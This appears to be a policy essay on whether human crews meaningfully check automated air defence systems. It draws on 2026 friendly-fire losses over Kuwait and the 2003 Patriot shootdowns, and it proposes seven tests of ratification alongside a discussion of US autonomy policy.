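On 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command's initial statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026), attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which had been facing attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

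Many readers would have taken this to mean a missile battery on the ground. Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story in which three people familiar with initial reports said a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that a single fighter may have launched three air-to-air missiles while responding to Iranian drones.

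The fighter explanation is more likely. TWZ could not confirm it independently but considered it consistent with the damage to one of the jets. It does not necessarily contradict Central Command, because a fighter sent up to intercept drones is part of a country's air defences.

Later reports have not settled the matter. In June, the Washington Examiner's *F-15 pilot shot down over Iran was downed in Kuwait month prior* (2026) still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the Congressional Research Service listed all three jets as lost to friendly fire. Neither Central Command nor Kuwait appears to have published final findings.

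If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire the missiles, humans had nearly as much control over the decision as they can have. The pilot would have chosen to attack, apparently three times, and no automatic mode could have launched the missiles simply because an operator didn't intervene. The pilot would still have depended on machines to find and perhaps identify the targets. Even in daylight, at about seven in the morning in Kuwait, a pilot firing from a distance might never have seen the jets clearly.

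A pilot who had wrongly concluded that the formation was hostile would have had the same reason to fire at each aircraft in it, so the three losses would reflect one error of judgement rather than three. Requiring human approval for every missile gives little extra protection when every approval rests on the same mistaken belief.

If a ground battery turns out to have been responsible after all, the case could be much closer to those of 2003. The lessons from it would then depend on how the system had classified the jets and how the operators responded.

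An American F-16 pilot ejected on 4 December 2026 because another US aircraft had wrongly targeted the jet, according to a preliminary Central Command finding reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026). The incident followed Iranian drone and missile attacks in the area. It is not yet clear whether anything hit the jet or how the other aircraft came to target it.

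In these cases, people with much more control than a Patriot crew had in automatic mode made the same kind of mistake. The cases can't show whether more control makes such mistakes rarer, because they include only occasions when the human check failed. Incidents in which nobody fires are seldom investigated at length. Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet that night without firing at it, but the published accounts do not explain why the crew held fire.

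## Which tests of ratification would have flagged the problem beforehand

In 2002, the Army could have used any of seven tests to check whether Patriot crews made substantive decisions or merely ratified the software's choices. One was already an official standard, but most of the others come from studies written after the shootdowns.

To keep the exercise fair, the examiner may use only evidence that existed before the invasion began on 20 March 2003. This includes test results and training materials that outsiders learned about later, because an Army examiner could have asked to see them.

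### Positive human control

Before the war, the official standard was "positive human control", which in practice required a person either to fire the weapon or to permit it to fire. Hawley traces the requirement to federal law, but the statute he quotes, from the late 1980s, was narrower. It barred agencies from developing strategic missile defences that could open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". It applied only to defences that attack missiles while their rocket engines are burning or soon afterwards, whereas Patriot intercepts short-range missiles on their way down.

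An examiner could have applied this standard by reading the manuals. Patriot would have passed in both modes, because an operator presses the ENGAGE button in semi-automatic mode and can stop the engagement in automatic mode. If the Army had required an "affirmative" decision for every shot, automatic mode would have failed, which would have exposed one cause of the F/A-18 shootdown. Semi-automatic mode, which the battery that shot down the Tornado was probably using, would still have passed.

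The standard of positive control is easy to meet because it doesn't measure what the crew contributes. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 engagements, five of them against friendly aircraft. One crew presses the button 1,000 times. Another crew switches to automatic mode and leaves the shelter, and the battery fires at the same 1,000 targets. The first crew exercised positive control throughout but didn't change the outcome. A third crew refuses to fire at three of the five friendly aircraft, yet its record of positive control is no better than the first crew's.

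The standard has some value because it ensures that somebody can stop the weapon and answer for its use. But a useful test of ratification has to compare what the battery does when it has a crew with what it would do without one.

### Independent evidence

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a 2021 study of air defence systems by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, sets out three conditions for human control at the moment of firing. One is that operators have "sufficient situational understanding". To meet this condition, an operator checking a label needs some evidence from outside the software that produced it.

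The examiner could have used a deployment plan to list each battery crew's sources of information about a track besides its own radar and computer. The list would have included IFF codes, data links and reports from Air Force radar planes. The examiner could then have counted how often this information reached the operator in time during an exercise.

Much of the data needed for this test already existed. Exercises had shown that crews could positively identify too few aircraft, and Coyle had reported in 1995 that the services matched tracks in different ways. The communications suite for the battery that shot down the Tornado was still on its way from the United States, and the people moving it could have told an examiner so. The test would have shown that the battery had almost no other way to recognise a friendly aircraft if its transponder failed, although nobody could have predicted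 that this Tornado's would.

For the F/A-18, the result depends on how the examiner counted sources. The battalion had working links and several batteries reporting to it, so it would have passed a simple count. A stricter examiner would have noticed that the batteries used the same kind of radar and the same software, so they could make the same mistake.

### Time to check

Bode and Watts also argue that air defence systems can work too fast, and on tasks too complex, for operators to deliberate. That suggests a test comparing how long the crew has before it must fire with how long it needs to get an answer from someone outside the battery. If a crew has 60 seconds and a radio check with the battalion takes 90, the answer will arrive too late to use.

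The Army knew roughly how much time it had against ballistic missiles, since it used automatic mode because that time was short. There is no public record of anyone measuring how long the check took. An examiner with a stopwatch could have done so in an afternoon, using the radios each battery would have in the field.

This test would have given only a very general warning relevant to the F/A-18, because it would have applied to every ballistic missile. For the Tornado, the result depends on the kind of check. If the crew had one minute, as the RAF Board estimated, they could have watched the track for a while, but probably could not have received an answer through the radio relay.

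The examiner would also have needed to time crews on aircraft mislabelled as missiles. A crew who think a jet is a missile aimed at their radar have to act before it arrives, while a crew who know it is a jet can let it come closer. The wrong label therefore leaves less time to discover the mistake. Timing crews only on correctly labelled aircraft would have understated the problem.

### Knowing when the software errs

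Bode and Watts also require that operators understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses. Hawley similarly argues that crews have to learn through experience when they can trust the system and when it needs closer scrutiny.

For this test, the examiner could have checked whether the training syllabus covered each known error in the reports of Patriot's operational tests. The examiner could then have briefly interviewed operators, asking them to explain which friendly aircraft the system might show as missiles.

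The Army could have made this comparison because its tests had revealed misclassified tracks. Hawley later found that this information had not reached training or procedures. The interview would have identified operators who believed that Patriot could not mistake an aircraft for a missile. The test would therefore have exposed a weakness that contributed to the Tornado shootdown, although it might not have revealed the specific problem of descending jets.

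This test would have been less useful for the F/A-18 shootdown if Hawley is right that interference between radars created a false track. An examiner in 2002 would probably have found no mention of this problem. In early March 2003, an examiner in Kuwait could have seen false missile tracks on the screens and found that crews knew about them but had no reliable way to tell them from real ones.

### Knowing which act fires the missile

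Bode and Watts add that operators should be able to abort an attack. Current US policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), goes further and requires a weapon's controls to be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing "what actions operators need to perform and which actions the system will perform".

In 2002 an examiner could have paused a simulated battle without warning and asked everyone at a console which mode the battery was in, what would happen if they gave the next order, and how they would stop it. No public record shows that anyone did this with Patriot crews, although Hawley had pointed out in 1994 that operators can lose track of an automated system's mode.

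The battery that shot down the Tornado would probably have passed, because an operator who presses a button marked ENGAGE knows what it does. In the F/A-18 case, the misunderstanding arose from the practice of leaving launchers on standby, which commanders adopted only after the Tornado shootdown, so no examiner could have tested for it before the war. Questions about modes might still have shown that battalion directors often did not know which mode their batteries were in, but there is no evidence on how common this was.

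Finding the specific problem would have required repeating the test in the 11 days between the shootdowns. Asking the tactical director "What happens if you bring the launchers to ready now?" could have been enough.

Current policy might not have required anyone to ask that question. The directive requires the services to watch for changes in a weapon's design or operating environment that call for further testing. On a narrow reading, an order to keep launchers on standby changes neither, but it gave a routine command a new and dangerous effect.

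### Past refusals

An auditor of any approval process might look for ratification by checking how often people refuse. If a crew has never refused a recommendation, its approval may be automatic. This test has no obvious source in the literature on Patriot.

The examiner would have needed a log of every recommendation, the crew's response and the target's true identity. Public accounts of the exercises include friendly aircraft that crews "shot down", but not the shots they refused. The only evidence from combat was stories of operators stopping engagements against friendly aircraft in 1991. An examiner who relied on those stories might have concluded that the human check was working.

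A complete log would also have been hard to interpret, because the software was usually right. Suppose it mislabels one track in 1,000, and a perfect crew refuses exactly those tracks. After 100 recommendations, there is a 90 per cent chance that this crew has refused nothing, in which case its log would look the same as that of a crew that approved everything.

A higher refusal rate isn't necessarily better either. The table compares three imaginary crews using that software.

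| Crew | False labels refused | Real missiles refused | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses one in ten at random | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Checks carefully | 80% | 5% | About 5% |

The crew that refuses at random does so twice as often as the careful crew, but it is far worse at protecting friendly aircraft and lets twice as many real missiles through. Unlike the other crews, the careful crew refuses false labels much more often than true ones. The examiner could not have measured that difference from the evidence available in 2002, so this test is inconclusive for both shootdowns.

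### Planted false tracks

The Defense Science Board recommended "unbriefed surprises" for training, in a passage Hawley and Mares quote, and these could also serve as a test. Instructors could insert false missile labels into exercises without telling the crews, then count how many the crews caught. If the exercises also included correctly labeled missiles, instructors could count how many the crews wrongly refused to engage.

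Crews who meet many planted errors will start to expect them. One solution is to give each of 20 crews a single false track in an otherwise ordinary exercise. If crews across the force catch about half of all false labels, about ten of the 20 will pass, and the chance that 18 or more will pass is about one in 5,000. Even this small trial could therefore tell a weak check from a strong one. The Army sent some 40 batteries to the war, so it had enough crews to run the trial, but it would have had to stop them from warning each other.

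Crews had made simulated attacks on friendly aircraft in earlier exercises, so the Army had reason to expect a poor result from the trial. Running it properly would have taken some work, because before the invasion Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false missile tracks.

The test would also have to give crews some way to tell the false track from a real missile. Otherwise, the only crews to refuse it would be those who also refused real missiles. A descending jet makes a fair test because it will slow down or turn. A radar ghost that flies like a ballistic missile may not be a fair test unless the crew can learn from another source that friendly jets are nearby.

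Planted tracks would probably have exposed the weakness behind the Tornado shootdown. They might also have shown that crews accepted false ballistic missile tracks too readily, but they would not have revealed that an order to prepare the launchers could fire them.

The people running a good trial can still spoil it. Hawley borrows the term "hollow test" from congressional auditors for a test that meets a testing requirement but adds no knowledge. He saw staff rewrite events during the 2006 test of Patriot's new software to work around the soldiers' weak performance. If instructors had done the same with the planted tracks, every crew could have passed.

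### The seven verdicts

| Test | What the examiner would have measured in 2002 | Did the data exist? | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive human control | Whether a person fires or can stop the shot | Yes | No warning | No warning, unless every shot needed active approval |
| Independent evidence | What each crew would know besides the software's label | Mostly | Clear warning | Warning only if sources had to be unlikely to share an error |
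| Time to check | Seconds available and seconds needed | Only the time available | Warning about radio checks | General warning about all ballistic missiles |
| Knowing when the software errs | Known errors compared with the syllabus and operators' answers | Yes, in Army documents | Warning | Little in 2002; partial warning from Kuwait in March 2003 |
| Knowing which act fires | Operators' answers when a simulation stops | No | No warning | None about the standby practice, which began later |
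| Past refusals | Refusals of true and false labels | Only anecdotes | No verdict | No verdict |
| Planted false tracks | False labels caught and real missiles refused | No, but exercises gave a hint | Probable warning | Probable warning about crews, but not about the launcher order |

The examiner could have failed Patriot on two tests, independent evidence and knowledge of the software's errors, without running a new exercise. Both results apply mainly to the Tornado shootdown. Even an examiner who used all seven tests would have missed the immediate cause of the launch against the F/A-18.

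### The nine successful engagements

The crews that engaged Iraq's ballistic missiles had the same training as those that shot down friendly aircraft. They too had little time and got most of their information from Patriot's own radars. The nine successful engagements would therefore also have failed the tests of evidence, time and knowledge.

That is a serious objection if the Army treats a failed test as proof that a battery is unsafe. A crew can ratify a correct label, and against a ballistic missile it may be right to do so quickly. But a failed test does show that the outcome will depend on the label and that the crew is unlikely to correct it. Whether commanders should accept this depends on the relative numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft in the sky. That balance favours speed much more in a mass missile attack than it did over Iraq in 2003.

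US policy makes a similar allowance for speed. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development, and again before the services use them. The Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or other crewed platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A Patriot battery guarding a base in automatic mode seems to fit this description. But the exemption depends on the weapon's purpose, regardless of how many friendly aircraft are flying nearby.

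Planted tracks deal with this objection better than the other tests because they show commanders both how many false labels a crew catches and how many real missiles it lets through in the process. Commanders can then decide whether the extra checking is worth it.

### Fitting the tests to a known outcome

These tests fit the shootdowns in part because the shootdowns helped inspire several of them. Bode and Watts studied both cases before publishing their conditions, and the Defense Science Board called for unbriefed surprises after reviewing the war. The test of whether operators know which act fires the missile closely matches the F/A-18 case.

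Hawley's 1992 paper is weak evidence against this objection. Hawley recalls that a warrant officer from the Army's investigation team read it and said it had "predicted everything", but the officer already knew how the airmen had died, and general cautions look like predictions in hindsight. Some of the ideas behind the tests were certainly in print before the war, including Bainbridge's criticism of designers and Hawley's 1994 remark about perfunctory participation, but nobody had turned them into a test with a pass mark.

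The cruiser Gettysburg's attack on two Navy jets in 2024 is a fairer trial of the tests because it played no part in creating them. The captain decided to fire and knew what he was ordering, and the strike group had plenty of evidence that the jets were friendly. On paper, the ship could have passed the tests of positive control, independent evidence and knowing which action fires the weapon. It would have failed the test of knowing the software's errors if Eyer is right that the Navy had not told the crew about them. This suggests that the knowledge test applies beyond Patriot, and that a crew with access to good evidence may fail to use it.

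One accident can't show how often the tests raise a false alarm. To find that out, researchers would have to apply them to forces that have never shot down a friendly aircraft. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems, but studied the operators' role in detail only for the systems behind five shootdowns, about which more information was public. Perhaps most air defence forces would have failed the tests in 2002. In that case, the Army could have learned from Patriot's results what to improve, but not that Patriot was more dangerous than other systems.

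### The case that the judgement lay upstream

All seven tests examine the people at the consoles, and someone could reasonably object that these are the wrong people to examine. On this view, people decided to shoot at tracks like the Tornado's long before the jet took off, when they chose the criteria by which Patriot would recognise an anti-radiation missile and wrote the rule that let crews fire in self-defence at whatever met those criteria. The crew then carried out that decision. The Ministry of Defence summary describes the launch this way: "Having met all classification criteria, the Patriot crew launched the missile".

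This argument has a lot of merit. The people who set the criteria and rules had much more time than the crew, and could consult intelligence on Iraq's weapons and the plan for the whole air campaign. They also faced a real choice, since broad criteria catch more real missiles but also more friendly jets, and narrow criteria catch fewer of both. The self-defence rule had a sound purpose too, because a crew whose radar is under attack cannot wait for permission. Armed forces often exercise judgement this way, by deciding in advance where, when and against what a weapon may be used.

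The argument also explains the nine successful engagements. Someone had judged correctly that objects flying in a certain way were ballistic missiles, and the crews applied that judgement quickly. On this account, the crew that shot down the Tornado efficiently carried out a bad decision. Narrower criteria might have prevented the missile label from appearing, so teaching the crew to doubt it would have been a roundabout remedy.

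Perhaps nobody upstream made a substantive decision either. Few people understood such settings, and no public evidence shows that a commander considered criteria specific to Iraq and rejected them. If the criteria came with the software, the commanders ratified a default much as the crew ratified a label. The self-defence rule is more likely to have been a real decision, because somebody had to issue rules of engagement for this war.

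Divided authority made it harder to judge beforehand whether Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles were safe for jets descending into Kuwait. Someone would have had to combine knowledge of flight procedures with knowledge of Patriot's software. According to the Ministry of Defence, an air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the US Army's air defence units.

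Each level could also assume that another had made the judgment. Developers relied on operators to catch classification errors, but operators had learned to trust the system.

The upstream argument fits the F/A-18 less well. People had earlier decided to use automatic mode against ballistic missiles, but commanders had since put the launchers on standby so that nobody would fire without a second look. The launch went against that more recent decision.

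Even so, a test based on this argument might have been more direct than any of the seven. Coalition jets had flown from Kuwait for years before the invasion. The Army could have run recordings of their return flights, with the IFF replies removed, through Patriot's classification software and counted how many it classified as missiles. The test would have needed no crew, and a few false labels would have been enough to prompt a discussion of the classification criteria. There is no public record of anyone trying this.

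### Control at the moment of firing or certification beforehand

Bode and Watts would not accept earlier judgement as a substitute for control by the operator. They recognise that designers can limit what a weapon does and commanders can limit where it operates, but they consider it decisive how person and machine interact at the moment of use.

Bode and Watts call human control in air defence "meaningless" in two senses. Operators often cannot deliberate, because of the system's speed, the complexity of its work and the demands on them. And as militaries have handed one task after another to machines, the remaining human control has become less meaningful. They argue that this has created a norm, an unspoken understanding that a minimal human role is acceptable. Patriot's history supports this claim, since the Army went from discouraging automatic mode to relying on it, apparently without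 testing whether operators could supervise it.

Their position has one clear advantage over the upstream argument. People who write general criteria cannot know the facts about a particular jet, so only someone present at the time can notice that the criteria have produced an absurd result. But calling control meaningless is too sweeping for Patriot as a whole, because the officers of Alpha Battery examined the data on a supposed missile and held their fire.

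Bode and Watts also want international law to make their conditions hard limits on developing autonomous weapons. Taken literally, this could rule out defences against missiles that arrive too quickly for an operator to scrutinise the machine's choice, and soldiers under attack from such missiles would have good reason to object.

Cummings draws nearly the opposite conclusion from similar evidence about human weakness. In 2019 she proposed "meaningful human certification" as a better goal than meaningful human control. She argues that people under time pressure are unreliable judges of a machine's advice, so having an operator in the loop does not guarantee safety. She says governments should instead demand rigorous testing before they use a weapon, and evidence that it performs better than people would in the same circumstances.

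A strict certifier would have had strong grounds to object to Patriot in 2002, when the Army had not yet completed a required flight test against an anti-radiation missile target and lacked adequate simulators for testing a battalion. Certification can also stop a flawed system. The US government abandoned its new air traffic control system in the 1990s after poor test results and resistance from controllers, an outcome Hawley calls a "safety veto".

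But Hawley's own experience shows how certifiers who cannot refuse can end up merely ratifying a system, much like operators who always press the button. After the 2006 test of Patriot's new software, his team came under "enormous pressure to pass the system on", with a promise that someone would fix the problems later.

A certificate also applies only to the conditions of the test. Patriot might have passed in open country with a few batteries and then produced false tracks when dozens operated close together. If the Army certifies the software without the crew, it learns nothing about how many errors the crew will catch. Hawley wants testers to measure the reliability of the crew and software together, and planted tracks would do this.

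The main disagreement is therefore over what to do when no crew can pass the tests. For ballistic missiles, Cummings has the better answer, because a rule requiring careful human scrutiny may let the missiles through. Bode and Watts have a stronger case on the Tornado. The Patriot crew had perhaps a minute, and a data link and some training in false alarms would have given them a reasonable chance of using it well.

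### What US policy requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank that annotated the 2023 version, noted that this wording had not changed and was central to the US position in talks at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clarify it.

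"Human judgment" sounds more demanding than "positive human control", but the Pentagon could decide that very little judgment is appropriate for a fast weapon. The requirement also concerns what the design allows, so a battery could satisfy it even if its crew approved every recommendation without checking it.

The rest of the policy section is more specific. It requires clear controls, realistic testing, training, feedback on the system's status, and technology that the relevant personnel can understand and audit. These provisions cover much of what an examiner would want to know about the software's errors and which act fires the weapon. But the section sets no minimum time for a human check, and it doesn't require evidence independent of the software or a measurement of how many false labels crews catch.

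On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that requires the Pentagon to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives early September as the deadline. It is not clear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a hurried revision of the directive could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would reduce the danger if the new rules shortened testing or left commanders and operators less room for judgement (Gallego, 2026). One of his six questions was how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous or AI-enabled systems (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026).

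Congress may set its own requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The bill would require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the Pentagon to collect reports of failures and near misses. If the records also covered operators' responses, an examiner could finally compare operators' refusals of true labels with their refusals of false ones. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the bill.

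The Senate committee's draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.
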